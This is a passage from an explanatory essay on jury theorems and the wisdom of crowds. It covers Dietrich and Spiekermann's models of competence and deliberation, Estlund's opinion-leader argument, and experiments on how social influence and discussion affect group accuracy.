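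| 3 | 0.896 | 0.104 | 0.658 | 0.677 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.058 | 0.677 | 0.717 |
| 11 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.695 | 0.796 |
| 101 | almost 1 | almost 0 | 0.700 | 0.993 |

Going from one voter to three raises accuracy by 0.096 on questions with sound evidence and lowers it by the same amount on questions with misleading evidence. The overall gain is 0.7 × 0.096 − 0.3 × 0.096 = 0.038. With eleven voters, the group's accuracy is less than half a percentage point below the limit it approaches as more voters are added.

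A large group that seldom copies an opinion leader can still approach certainty, because its members' own judgments provide further information about the truth. In Dietrich and List's model, votes are connected to the truth only through the evidence. In a criminal trial where guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and evidence is sound 70 per cent of the time in either case, even a unanimous vote by ten million jurors therefore cannot justify more than 70 per cent confidence in guilt.

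### The competence-sensitive jury theorem

Dietrich and List assume that every juror is more likely than not to read any given evidence as the ideal observer would. Economists who share a faulty theory may not meet that condition, because most of them might misinterpret evidence that is good enough to predict a recession. In their 2012 paper, Dietrich and Spiekermann drop the ideal observer and consider only voters' competence on each problem, meaning how likely they are to be right. A problem counts as easy if competence is above one half and difficult if it is below, whether the difficulty comes from the evidence, a theory or a hot room.

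They replace Condorcet's competence premise with a condition called tendency to competence. It requires that all voters have the same probability *c* of being correct on any given problem, and that for every ε above zero, *c* equals ½ + ε at least as often as ½ − ε. For example, competence of 0.6 must be at least as common as 0.4, and competence of 0.8 at least as common as 0.2. When competence varies continuously, the same comparison applies to probability densities.

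If votes are independent within each problem and competence has this tendency, majority accuracy never falls as voters are added in pairs, and it tends to

$$P(c>\tfrac12)+\tfrac12P(c=\tfrac12)$$

The limit is the share of easy problems plus half the share of problems on which voters do exactly as well as chance. It is below 1 unless voters do better than chance on every problem.

In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's illustrations, voters have competence 1 on 10 per cent of problems, 0.8 on 20 per cent, 0.6 on 35 per cent, 0.4 on 20 per cent, 0.2 on 10 per cent and 0 on the remaining 5 per cent. A single voter is right 57 per cent of the time. Majority accuracy rises to 58.7 per cent with three voters and 61.2 per cent with eleven, and approaches 65 per cent, the share of problems with competence above one half, as the number of voters grows.

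The proof matches each easy problem with an equally difficult one. A majority of voters with competence 0.4 is wrong exactly as often as a majority with competence 0.6 is right. Going from one voter to three therefore adds 0.048 to accuracy at level 0.6 and removes 0.048 at level 0.4. Since the first level covers 35 per cent of problems and the second only 20 per cent, the net gain is 0.15 × 0.048 = 0.0072. The levels 0.8 and 0.2 contribute another 0.0096 in the same way, while the levels 1 and 0 contribute nothing, because extra votes can't change those outcomes. For any number of levels, the calculation becomes

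$$A_n=\Gamma+\sum_{c>1/2}M_n(c)\,[P(c)-P(1-c)]$$

where Γ is the share of difficult problems plus half the share with competence exactly one half. Tendency to competence makes every bracket zero or positive, and *M*ₙ(*c*) never falls as *n* increases, so the sum can't fall either. It stops rising when the majority is practically certain to be right on the easy problems and wrong on the difficult ones.

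Applying the jury theorem does not require a complete list of common causes. Suppose an observer cannot tell voters apart, so the probability of any pattern of right and wrong votes depends only on how many are right. If there is an unlimited supply of such voters, Bruno de Finetti's theorem shows that their votes behave as if a number between 0 and 1 were first drawn at random and each voter were then right independently with that probability. This number is the share of a very large group that would vote correctly on the problem, and it can replace *c* in the jury theorem. Krishna Ladha proved a similar result in 1993 for a narrower family of distributions.

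For a large group, the theorem implies that improving the problems helps more than adding voters. In the example with sound and misleading evidence, making the evidence sound on another 5 per cent of questions would raise the limit from 0.70 to 0.75, far more than any number of voters beyond eleven could add. Dietrich and Spiekermann make a similar case for education and for discussion, which can make a difficult problem easy by revealing evidence that some voters lacked.

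They also argue that discussion no longer threatens independence, because it becomes part of the problem and so one of the facts held fixed. That is correct, but discussion can still threaten the competence premise, because a discussion that spreads a mistake turns an easy problem into a difficult one.

### Objections and exceptions

Tendency to competence is a stronger condition than its name suggests, because it can fail even when easy problems outnumber difficult ones. *Independent Opinions?* warns that larger groups may do worse when the competence levels on easy and difficult problems are unequal distances from one half. If competence is 0.9 on 60 per cent of problems and 0.4 on the rest, one voter is right 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy rises to 0.724 with three voters, but falls to 0.698 with eleven and approaches 0.60 in very large groups. Large groups gain little on the easy problems,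 where one voter is already right 90 per cent of the time, and lose more on the difficult ones, where one voter is right 40 per cent of the time but a large majority is almost always wrong.

Dietrich and Spiekermann regard such lopsided cases as artificial, since most distributions used in modelling are symmetric in the values they allow. That defence seems weak, because a distribution can allow both 0.4 and 0.6 without making 0.6 more common, and competence could easily be just below one half on many questions that involve a popular misconception. Settling the matter for a particular group requires measuring its competence on individual questions, not just its average competence.

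The theorem also assumes that all voters are equally competent on each problem. Copies of one model with the same prompt satisfy this automatically, but people seldom do. If two independent voters of competence 0.6 join one of competence 0.9, the majority's accuracy is 0.792, lower than the 0.9 of the best voter alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes unequal competence as the main threat to the claim that larger groups are more reliable. One reply is to compare groups drawn at random from the same population, so that larger groups do not have worse members on average. Another is that organisers often can't identify the better voters, and so can't reliably choose a superior small group.

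Another response to the ceiling is to change what counts as correct. An acquittal may be the justified verdict when proof is lacking, even if the defendant did commit the crime. Dietrich notes that near-certainty in very large groups becomes more plausible if "correct" means justified by all the information spread among the voters. In Dietrich and List's model, a large jury approaches certainty of matching the ideal interpretation, but only if jurors are better than chance at interpreting every possible body of evidence. That condition can fail in mathematics, where the available facts logically settle whether a proof is valid, yet a subtle error may fool most of the people who check it.

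Condorcet's original conclusion is most plausible when each new voter brings new evidence. Dietrich and List contrast jurors in a courtroom, where an extra juror adds only another reading of the same evidence, with jurors who each see the crime scene from a different angle and find a separate clue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run their own test for a virus on the same patient. If every test is more likely to be right than wrong, whether or not the virus is present, and the tests err independently, the majority's accuracy tends to 1 as more doctors are added.

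Even separate tests can share a hidden cause of error, such as something in the patient's physiology. Suppose each test is right with probability 0.8 on most patients but only 0.2 on the one in twenty who has such a condition. A single test is right 77 per cent of the time, and the majority of a very large number of tests is right 95 per cent of the time. More tests of the same kind can't raise that figure, but a test that works differently might detect the virus in patients the others get wrong.

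## What deliberation does to the evidence behind votes

Doctors who compare test results before voting learn more, but their votes no longer rest on separate evidence. Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld argued in 1988 that the jury theorem covers only voters who make up their minds without group discussion, while supporters of deliberation stress that it makes voters more competent. Whether the gain in competence outweighs the loss of independence depends on which pieces of evidence voters share and how many people end up relying on each.

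### Following a leader without losing independence

Estlund (1994) argued in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that voters can follow the same opinion leader and remain independent of one another. In the main example, the leader does not vote and is right on 80 per cent of questions. Two voters are each right on 60 per cent of questions and agree with the leader on 60 per cent.

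| | Both voters right | Only one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader right | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Leader wrong | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The probability that both voters are right is 0.26 + 0.10 = 0.36, which equals 0.6², as independence requires. Estlund compares them with two voters of competence 0.55 who ignore the leader. In that comparison, following the leader raises competence without reducing independence.

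The voters must choose well when to follow the leader. If they agreed with the leader on a random 60 per cent of questions, each would be right with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. Estlund shows that such blind deference makes votes dependent, except in special cases such as an infallible leader.

The voters in the example are independent overall because two opposite effects cancel. When the leader is wrong, the voters are always both right or both wrong. When the leader is right, the chance that one voter is right falls from 0.625 to 0.52 if the other is right. Estlund admits that such a balance seems unlikely in real voting and offers another set of figures, in which the voters are supposedly independent overall as well as when the leader is right and when the leader is wrong.

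Those figures fail the last test. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right half the time, so independent voters would both be right 25 per cent of the time, but the figures give 23.75 per cent. No adjustment can fix this, because the voters are right 62.5 per cent of the time when the leader is right and 50 per cent when the leader is wrong, and otherwise independent votes become correlated when competence varies with a common cause.

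The cancellation becomes impossible in a large group, because the possible negative correlation between voters shrinks as the group grows. With Estlund's figures, no group of more than 96 voters can have every pair independent. If the voters instead judge separately once the leader's view is fixed, the correlation between their errors is only about 0.01, but majority accuracy can't exceed 0.9, because the majority has only an even chance of being right when the leader is wrong.

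Following the leader may still be worthwhile. A group of 101 such voters is right about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for 101 voters of competence 0.55 who ignore the leader. But Estlund's estimate for large electorates is too high. It treats 10,000 voters in 20 factions, each with its own leader, as at least 9,980 independent voters. With the same competences, and separate judgments within each faction, the effective number of independent voters is about 1,600, which is far more than the number of factions but well below Estlund's figure.

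### A model of who holds which evidence

Estlund's figures describe how often voters are right, while Dietrich and Spiekermann (2025), in *Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds*, model the evidence behind the votes. In their model, a group chooses between two options, +1 and −1, which are equally likely to be correct. There are *S* sources of evidence, such as a witness report, a statistic or an argument. Each source yields a number whose sign shows which option it supports and whose size shows how strongly.

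These numbers follow a normal distribution centred on the correct option, with standard deviation σ, and the sources' errors are independent. A single source therefore indicates the correct option with probability Φ(1/σ), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. This probability is 0.691 when σ = 2.

Each voter has some probability of access to each source. Voters add up the numbers from the sources they hold and vote for +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. A total of zero means abstention. This simple rule is the best use a voter can make of those sources. For evidence *e*, the logarithm of how much more probable *e* is under +1 than under −1 is

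$$\log\frac{f(e\mid +1)}{f(e\mid -1)}=\frac{(e+1)^2-(e-1)^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{2e}{\sigma^2}$$

where *f* is the density of the normal distribution. These logarithms add up across independent sources, so the sign of the total shows which option is more probable.

Deliberation has two steps. First, each person shares each of their sources with some probability. Then, with some probability, each person absorbs each shared source they did not already have. A person may fail to share a source because they stay silent or cannot put an intuition into words, and a listener may fail to absorb one because they do not understand it. Nobody loses a source, and the value of the evidence does not change. Everyone then votes based on their new total evidence.

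Even a voter who holds every source can be wrong. If +1 is correct, the sum of all *S* numbers has mean *S* and standard deviation σ√*S*, so its sign is right with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt S}{\sigma}\right)$$

For five sources and σ = 2, this is Φ(1.118) = 0.868. Adding voters or deliberating longer cannot take the majority above this ceiling. Raising it requires more sources or less noisy ones. At the same σ, nine sources would give 0.933 and twenty would give 0.987.

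### Five voters and one misleading piece of evidence

Suppose that +1 is correct and five voters each hold one piece of evidence: +1, +1, +1, +1 and −1.5. Suppose also that everyone absorbs any evidence that anyone shares.

| What the voters share | Totals of the four voters who began with +1 | Total of the voter who began with −1.5 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1 each | −1.5 | 4–1, correct |
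| Only the −1.5 | −0.5 each | −1.5 | 5–0, wrong |
| The −1.5 and one +1 | −0.5 for its sharer, +0.5 for the other three | −0.5 | 3–2, correct |
| Everything | +2.5 each | +2.5 | 5–0, correct |

The evidence as a whole favours the correct option by 2.5 throughout. When only the misleading piece circulates, all five voters include it in their totals, while each of the other pieces still enters only one voter's total. All five then vote for the wrong option, although nobody reasons badly. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that each voter's opinion after discussion is still the best one given the sources that voter has.

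That proof leaves out what voters could learn from one another's votes. Voters who remembered the 4–1 split before the discussion could work out that other people held positive evidence they had not heard, but voters in the model learn only from sources. The model also assumes that voters recognise a source they already have, so they never count it twice. In real discussion, people may treat three repetitions of one report as three reports.

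### How a majority wastes evidence

According to Dietrich and Spiekermann, majority voting can misuse evidence in three ways. One is that it overcounts widespread evidence, because a source that reaches more voters affects more votes. If two jurors rely on the same witness and a third relies on a fingerprint, the witness's testimony can decide the verdict even when the fingerprint is stronger evidence.

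Majority voting also ignores how strong each voter's total evidence is. A voter with a total of +3 gets one vote, the same as a voter with a total of −1. Two voters with totals of −1 therefore outvote the better-informed voter, even if all three voters' evidence comes from separate sources and the combined total is +1.

The remaining failure involves complementary evidence, pieces of which support a different conclusion together than they do separately. Dietrich and Spiekermann adapt an example from Barelli and colleagues (2022) in which a group should accept a political candidate only if the candidate is a centrist. One voter sees signs that the candidate is far to the left, and another sees signs that the candidate is far to the right. Each voter would reject the candidate based on their own evidence, but the conflicting signs together suggest a centrist whom both observed with error.

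Adding up separate numbers cannot capture such a case, so the paper extends the model to sources whose combined meaning differs from the sum of their separate meanings. It then proves that, if nobody forgets anything, discussion cannot make this failure more common over sources the group already had. Two people who each hold half of an argument may both end up with the whole, and anyone who already had the whole argument keeps it.

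Discussion usually helps with unequal evidence as well, because poorly informed voters catch up, but it can make overcounting worse. Dietrich and Spiekermann measure overcounting by spread imbalance. For each pair of sources, they divide the difference in the number of holders by the average number of holders, then average the results over all pairs. In the five-voter example, spread imbalance is 0 before discussion, rises to 0.53 when only the −1.5 circulates, and returns to 0 when everyone shares.

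### The theorems before and after discussion

Dietrich and Spiekermann prove one jury theorem for groups that vote without talking and another for groups that talk first. In both, majority accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, and stays below it if there is a source that no one is certain to have.

Without discussion, a group's accuracy approaches the ceiling as the group grows if each voter's probability of having access to each source exceeds 2^(−1/*S*) by some fixed margin, where *S* is the number of sources. For five sources the threshold is 0.871, at which a voter has all five with probability 0.871⁵, or one half. Above the threshold, most members of a large group have the complete evidence and vote as an ideal observer would. Few real electorates could meet this condition.

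Discussion lets voters make up for poor access to sources by absorbing what others share. In one illustration, each voter initially has each source with probability 0.2, shares it with probability 0.5 and absorbs what others share with probability 0.85. In a large group, somebody almost certainly shares every source. A voter then lacks a given source with probability 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12, so holds all five with probability 0.88⁵ = 0.53. That is just enough for the majority's accuracy to approach 0.868 as the group grows. The general condition is that the product of the two failure probabilities stays below 1 − 2^(−1/*S*), again by a fixed margin, and that new members keep contributing.

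Discussion can therefore spread sources that members already hold, while adding members makes it more likely that someone holds a given source. In a group of nine where each member has a 0.2 probability of access to a particular source, there is a 13 per cent chance that nobody holds it, and in the basic model discussion alone can't supply it. Adding people does not ensure that those who hold a source share it. This difference is easy to miss in classical jury theorems, because large groups of independent voters approach certainty without any discussion.

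### When discussion lowers accuracy

The theorem about discussion concerns very large groups, so Dietrich and Spiekermann simulated a smaller one, with nine voters, σ = 2 and, in all but one scenario, five sources. They ran a million rounds for each combination of access, sharing and absorbing probabilities.

Discussion raised majority accuracy in every reported scenario where people shared readily, all sources were equally easy to share and absorb, and everyone took part on the same terms. It also reduced inequality between voters' evidence. In one scenario it increased spread imbalance, but the benefits outweighed the harm.

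Elsewhere in the simulations, four kinds of discussion were harmful. In one, people share little but absorb a lot. If each person shares a source with probability only 0.1, perhaps one or two sources come up, and everyone who hears them relies on them. Discussion can also be harmful when some sources are much easier to share than others, as a simple statistic is easier to share than a subtle argument, or when listeners absorb some sources much more readily than others.

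The remaining kind of discussion is among voters whose evidence is entirely private, which is Condorcet's own setting. Nine voters each hold a different source, so their votes are independent given the correct answer, and each source counts once. With σ = 2, each voter has competence 0.691, and the majority is right with probability 0.890 before any discussion. Discussion can easily make some sources count more than others. The next table shows majority accuracy when some voters share their sources and all nine use everything that is shared.

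| Number of the nine sources shared | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.890 |
| 1 | 0.797 |
| 5 | 0.868 |
| 7 | 0.907 |
| 9 | 0.933 |

Sharing one source raises the competence of eight of the nine voters from 0.691 to 0.760 but makes the majority less accurate. All nine totals now include the same number, so when it is badly wrong it misleads most of them. With five sources shared, the five people who shared them hold exactly the same evidence, so they vote the same way and decide the outcome. The majority's accuracy is then Φ(√5/2), or 0.868. The group needs to share at least seven of the nine sources to do better than it would by sharing none.

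In an early version of the simulations, which Dietrich and Spiekermann presented in 2022, voters with private evidence shared it with probability one half. Seven or more of nine sources are then shared only about 9 per cent of the time. Discussion would help even here if voters shared and absorbed nearly all the evidence, because everyone would then have almost all of it.

Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the classical setting has biased the debate against deliberation, since real voters rarely have perfectly separate evidence. Their point is fair for juries and electorates, where many people already rely on the same reports. It applies less to a panel of specialists who each ran a different test, because a short discussion of one striking result could leave them worse off than no discussion.

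In all four harmful examples, accuracy fell as spread imbalance rose. Greater inequality between voters never lowered accuracy unless spread imbalance rose too. A likely reason is that discussion can make an uneven spread of sources more uneven. A source that many people hold is more likely to be mentioned, and so to reach the rest of the group, although it also has fewer people left to reach. Well-informed people have no similar tendency to gain more evidence than others.

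Based on these patterns, Dietrich and Spiekermann recommend discussion in which everyone contributes substantially, though not necessarily equally, and no source has an advantage. They conjecture from simulations, but have not proved, that such discussion improves accuracy from any plausible starting point. The conjecture also reflects the basic model's assumption that all sources are equally reliable. If some evidence is known to be better, a chair who gives all of it equal time could waste the group's attention.

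Even the conjecture has exceptions. Suppose two of nine people hold all the available evidence and the other seven hold none. Before discussion, the seven abstain, so the two decide on the full evidence. After discussion, the seven, who have each absorbed only part of the evidence, can outvote them.

### Voters with identical sources

If all voters have the same sources, discussion changes nothing. Their evidence adds up to the same total, so they already agree, and nobody can tell the others anything new. Copies of a language model with the same prompt come close to this case, except that random sampling may affect their answers in two ways.

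The random draws may lead one copy to a relevant fact or reasoning step that the others missed. In the model's terms, that copy has access to a source the others lack, although all had the same chance of reaching it. Discussion can then help for the usual reasons. Giving each copy a different document would create such differences on purpose.

The other possibility is noise, an influence on the answer that is unrelated to the truth. Dietrich and Spiekermann's extended model allows for such influences, such as prejudice about a defendant's skin colour. Private noise tends to cancel out in a vote. Suppose nine copies hold the same five sources, and each copy's total also includes separate random noise with mean zero and the same variance as the combined evidence. One copy is right with probability 0.785, and a silent majority vote is right with probability 0.850, close to the ceiling of 0.868.

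Discussion can remove this benefit. If each copy mistakes the others' noise for evidence and adds it to its own total, every total contains the evidence once and the noise from all nine copies. All nine then agree, but they are right with probability only 0.638, which is worse than one copy alone. If each copy instead averages the nine original totals, accuracy is 0.856, slightly better than the silent vote. Discussion among voters with identical evidence can therefore improve only slightly on a silent vote, but it can make them much less accurate if they mistake one another's random errors for information.

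### When only dissenters speak

Dietrich and Spiekermann treat sharing as a matter of chance. In Ding and Pivato's model (*Deliberation and epistemic democracy*, 2021), people decide whether to speak. Explaining evidence takes effort, so they do it only when they disagree with the current majority. Everyone wants the group to be right and discloses only evidence that supports their present opinion, which may change as they listen.

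Ding and Pivato ask whether a group makes the same decision after discussion as it would have made if all the evidence were public. In their model, each piece of evidence is worth +1 or −1, and all pieces are equally reliable. Each person votes according to the sign of the sum of their private evidence and all public evidence. Discussion stops when nobody is both willing and able to disclose more.

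The outcome of deliberation depends on whether dissenters speak one at a time or all at once. Suppose three people each hold one positive piece of evidence, two each hold one negative piece, and a sixth has none. The overall balance is +1, and the initial vote is 3–2 for the positive option, with one abstention. If both dissenters speak at once, the public total becomes −2. The three people with positive evidence now have totals of −1, so everyone supports the negative option, against the balance of the group's evidence, and nobody has a reason to say more.

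If only one dissenter speaks, the public total is −1, so the three people with positive evidence are neutral. In this model, a neutral person also dissents from a negative majority, so one of them discloses a positive piece of evidence. The exchange continues until all the negative evidence is public, and the group settles on the positive option with one positive piece still private.

Ding and Pivato prove that speaking one at a time always leads to the full-evidence decision when nobody's private evidence overlaps, at least one person's private evidence is evenly balanced, and the public evidence starts out evenly balanced. The public evidence can also start out unbalanced if somebody disagrees with the side it favors. When people speak simultaneously, the guarantee requires that the public evidence start out balanced, that at most four people have private evidence that leans one way, and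 that people whose remaining private evidence is evenly balanced stay silent.

These results show that a group can decide well without sharing everything, as long as disagreement keeps drawing out the relevant evidence. They also depend on the pieces of evidence being equally strong. In the earlier example, the voter with −1.5 is the only dissenter from a 4–1 majority and so speaks first. That disclosure moves each of the other four from positive to −0.5. Nobody dissents any longer, so the four positive pieces stay private even though the voters speak one at a time.

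## Experiments on social influence and discussion in human groups

In the models of Ding and Pivato and of Dietrich and Spiekermann, people make good use of any evidence they receive. Real people may ignore good evidence, copy a confident neighbour or give way to a majority, so experiments are needed to find out whether interaction helps them. In most of these experiments, participants estimate a number, such as a distance or a price, and researchers treat the average as the group's answer. Fewer experiments involve voting, and the results for numerical estimates only partly apply to votes.

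### Seeing other people's estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested 144 students in Zurich in groups of twelve. The students, who could not talk to each other, answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the length of the border with Italy. They gave five estimates in a row for each question and earned money for coming close to the truth. On two questions they did not see the others' answers, on two they saw the group's average from the previous round, and on two they saw every estimate.

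When students saw other students' answers, their estimates converged sharply, but the error of the group's average did not fall significantly. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, and the students grew more confident than those who did not see others' answers. Anyone who treated their close agreement as independent confirmation would have been misled.

A standard identity shows what these results imply. If *x*ᵢ are the estimates, *x̄* is their mean and θ is the truth, then

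$$(\bar x-\theta)^2=\frac1n\sum_i (x_i-\theta)^2-\frac1n\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2$$

The squared error of a group's mean estimate equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates, which researchers call diversity. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people estimate 60, 90 and 120. The mean is 90, so the group's squared error is 100, which is the average individual squared error of 700 minus a diversity of 600. If all three now adopt the mean, diversity falls to 0 and the average individual squared error falls to 100, but the group's squared error is still 100.

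When diversity falls and the group's error does not change, individuals must have become more accurate on average. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (Becker, Guilbeault and Smith, 2021) reports that Farrell pointed out this benefit in the Zurich results in a reply published in 2011. Becker and colleagues reanalysed those results and found that the mean estimate improved in 72 per cent of trials. That figure does not measure the size of the improvements, so the average gain could still have been too small to be significant.

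Lorenz and colleagues report that the group's error fell slightly, and attribute this to the kind of average they showed participants. They scored the groups by the geometric mean, which was below the true value. They showed participants the arithmetic mean, which a few enormous guesses had pulled far above most answers, so seeing it happened to move people's estimates towards the truth.

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, in *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014), were surprised by the Zurich finding because earlier work had found that feedback in the form of statistics or arguments improved accuracy. They let people chat as well as see one another's estimates. The mean estimate improved in 55 per cent of trials, by Becker, Guilbeault and Smith's count.

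### Who moves and whom they see

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, varied whose answers people could see. They recruited people online, placed them in networks of 40, and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the number of sweets in a jar. Each person answered alone, then revised twice after seeing their neighbours' average answer. In the decentralised networks, everyone had four neighbours. In the centralised, star-shaped networks, one person was connected to all the others, who saw only that person's answer.

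Across 13 decentralised networks, the average error of the group mean fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, and it fell in 12 of the 13. Diversity fell much further, from 0.96 to 0.55. Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* reports that influence made the group's estimates less accurate in the star networks.

Some algebra reconciles the decentralised result with the one from Zurich. Suppose everyone sees the group mean, and person *i* moves a fraction *a*ᵢ of the way towards it. The mean then changes by

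$$\bar x_{\text{new}}-\bar x=\frac1n\sum_i a_i(\bar x-x_i)=-\operatorname{Cov}(a,x)$$

If everyone moves by the same fraction, the covariance is zero and the mean does not change, however much diversity the group loses. The mean improves only if people on the opposite side of it from the truth move further than people on the same side as the truth. In the example with a truth of 100, suppose the person who said 60 moves 60 per cent of the way to the mean of 90 and the person who said 120 moves 30 per cent. Their new estimates are 78 and 111, and the mean rises to 93. If the two people swap fractions, the mean falls to 87.

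Becker, Brackbill and Centola found that a group's mean estimate improves when more accurate people revise less. More accurate people plausibly do revise less on factual questions, since someone who knows roughly how many calories a meal contains has reason to keep their estimate. Madirolas and de Polavieja's 2015 paper *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using such differences in stubbornness when combining estimates.

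In a star network, the central person's answer has far more influence than anyone else's. If the other 39 people have a mean estimate of 90 and each moves 30 per cent of the way to a central estimate of 60, their mean falls to 81. If the central estimate is 120, their mean rises to 99. The central person plays the same role as an opinion leader in a vote. The group's mean becomes more accurate if the central person is correct or errs in the opposite direction from everyone else, and less accurate if the central person errs further in the same direction.

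Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and concluded that network structure alone is not enough to predict the effect of social influence, because the effect of network structure depends on how the initial estimates are distributed.

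For example, students in the Zurich experiment were asked for the population density of Switzerland, which was 184 people per square kilometre. Their median answer was 130, but a few huge guesses raised the average to 2,644. A group that converged on that average would do far worse than one that followed a single typical member.

### Small discussions inside a large crowd

People in these networks saw numbers but could not explain them. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) let people talk face to face. At a public event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people wrote down answers to eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute per question. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

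The main comparison uses the 280 groups with complete data, or 1,400 people. The average of four group answers had 49.2 per cent less error than the average of all 1,400 initial estimates. Almost all the error left in an average of 1,400 estimates is error that most people share. Discussion reduced this shared error, making the groups' agreed answers less biased than the averages of their members' first estimates.

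Answering a second time did not by itself produce the gain. On the four questions that nobody discussed, revised answers reduced the crowd's error by less than 3 per cent. Navajas and colleagues also could not reproduce the groups' accuracy with any of seven simple rules for combining the first estimates, including taking the median and giving more weight to confident or stubborn members. In a laboratory repeat of the experiment, 100 students rated sharing arguments and reasoning together as the procedure that had contributed most. The average estimate of four of these student groups was also more accurate than that of the whole Buenos Aires crowd.

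Discussion made people's estimates more alike within each group but less alike across groups. Taking revised estimates from people in different groups, rather than from everyone in a few groups, cut the error by a further 26 per cent on average. However, a single group's answer was no better than the average of five independent estimates.

These results rest on only four discussed questions, and the repeat used the same four. The tiny *p*-values come from repeatedly resampling one crowd, so they can't show how well the method would work on other questions.

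### From estimates to votes

A group answering a yes-or-no question cannot compromise on a middle position, as a group split between estimates of 60 and 120 can by settling on 90. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith tested how this affects accuracy in a preregistered experiment with 60 trials of 20 people. Each person judged whether a quantity was above or below a threshold, such as whether more than 60 per cent of Americans think science and technology improve their lives. They then saw how the others had answered and could change their vote. Everyone answered at the same time, which ruled out the information cascades that can arise when people answer in turn.

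In the 33 groups that began with a correct majority, the share of correct votes rose by 9.3 percentage points on average. In the 26 that began with a wrong majority, it fell by 6.3 points. One group started with 47 per cent of its members right and ended with 74 per cent wrong.

As in the estimation experiments, more accurate people changed their answers less often. Only 13 per cent of those who were right at first switched, against 21 per cent of those who were wrong. But this difference was not enough to overturn wrong majorities. Suppose 12 of 20 people are wrong. If a quarter of the eight who are right switch, the majority gains two people, so more than one in six of its original members must switch the other way for it to shrink, and people who see that most others agree with them seldom switch.

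The effect on the verdicts was small. No correct majority shrank, and only four of the 26 wrong ones did, so at most four verdicts could have changed from wrong to right. The average share of correct votes across the 59 groups rose by about 2.4 percentage points. The main harm was that the margin grew whether or not the majority was right, which made it a worse guide to how much to trust the majority.

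Exchanging numerical estimates before a vote can enlarge a wrong majority, even when the mean estimate improves. When a group votes on whether a quantity is below some threshold after converging on one estimate, the initial majority grows unless the threshold lies between the group's initial median and that final estimate. In one trial from the 2017 network experiment, people estimated the calories in a meal that contained 729. Their mean estimate was 435 at first, and 74 per cent would have wrongly said yes if asked to vote on whether the meal contained fewer than 600. After they saw one another's estimates, the mean rose to 466, closer to the truth, but the share who would have said yes rose to 84 per cent.

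These hypothetical votes come from a reanalysis in which Becker, Guilbeault and Smith chose the thresholds. A threshold picked at random from people's own estimates would satisfy the condition for a growing majority 79 per cent of the time. They recommend that groups that must vote do so independently, or discuss facts without revealing opinions. Arguments might let a well-informed minority win, but their experiment did not allow any. They expect such reversals to be rare and cite studies of jury deliberations in which the initial majority usually won.

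### Discussion before a vote on two answers

Burdea and Woon (2025), in *Getting it right*, compared majority voting with and without prior discussion, the comparison most relevant to the jury theorem. They asked 250 students at the University of Pittsburgh to judge whether political and factual statements were true or false. Groups of five decided by majority vote, and each member earned a dollar if the group was right. In some sessions members voted without communicating, and in others they could first exchange typed messages for up to three minutes. Students relied on whatever they happened to know, whereas in hidden-profile tasks experimenters divide the relevant facts among the members.

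Overall, chat raised the accuracy of group decisions from 53.1 to 59.7 per cent. The effect depended on the difficulty of the statement, which Burdea and Woon measured by how many students leaned towards the correct answer beforehand. The last column of the table shows the group accuracy that five independent voters would have achieved, calculated by applying the binomial formula to individual accuracy after chat. These figures are approximate because the calculation treats all statements in the same row as equally hard.

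| Statements | One voter, silent | Majority, silent | One voter, after chat | Majority, after chat | Majority after chat if votes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Medium | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Hard | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Without chat, majorities did about as well as the jury theorem predicts for five independent voters. After chat, a majority was only about as accurate as one of its members, whatever the difficulty. This is because unanimous votes were more common after chat, making up 65 to 70 per cent of votes, compared with 15 to 20 per cent without it.

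On easy statements, chat therefore made the students slightly more accurate as individuals but clearly less accurate as groups. On hard statements, which most people get wrong at first, chat made both individuals and groups more accurate. Groups improved because their members did, and also because votes became less independent, which reduces how much majority voting amplifies errors when voters are usually wrong.

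Burdea and Woon had not expected the loss on easy statements, and suggest that chat may spread doubt and push decisions towards guesswork. Lost independence between voters fits the results better, because doubt should also have made individual votes less accurate, and it did not. The split by difficulty was exploratory, but the pattern held under several other ways of classifying the statements.

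People discussed harder statements at greater length and with more facts and arguments, while about half the messages on easy statements simply contained the word "true" or "false" or some variant. One group approved a false statement about immigration after four messages that each only announced a vote for "true".

A more recent experiment found almost no effect of discussion. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two AI systems. Some then discussed the choice for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator. These participants' individual accuracy rose from 52.0 per cent before reading the debate to 63.0 per cent afterwards, but the gain was not significant after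 correction for multiple tests. After the discussion, their accuracy was 62.2 per cent.

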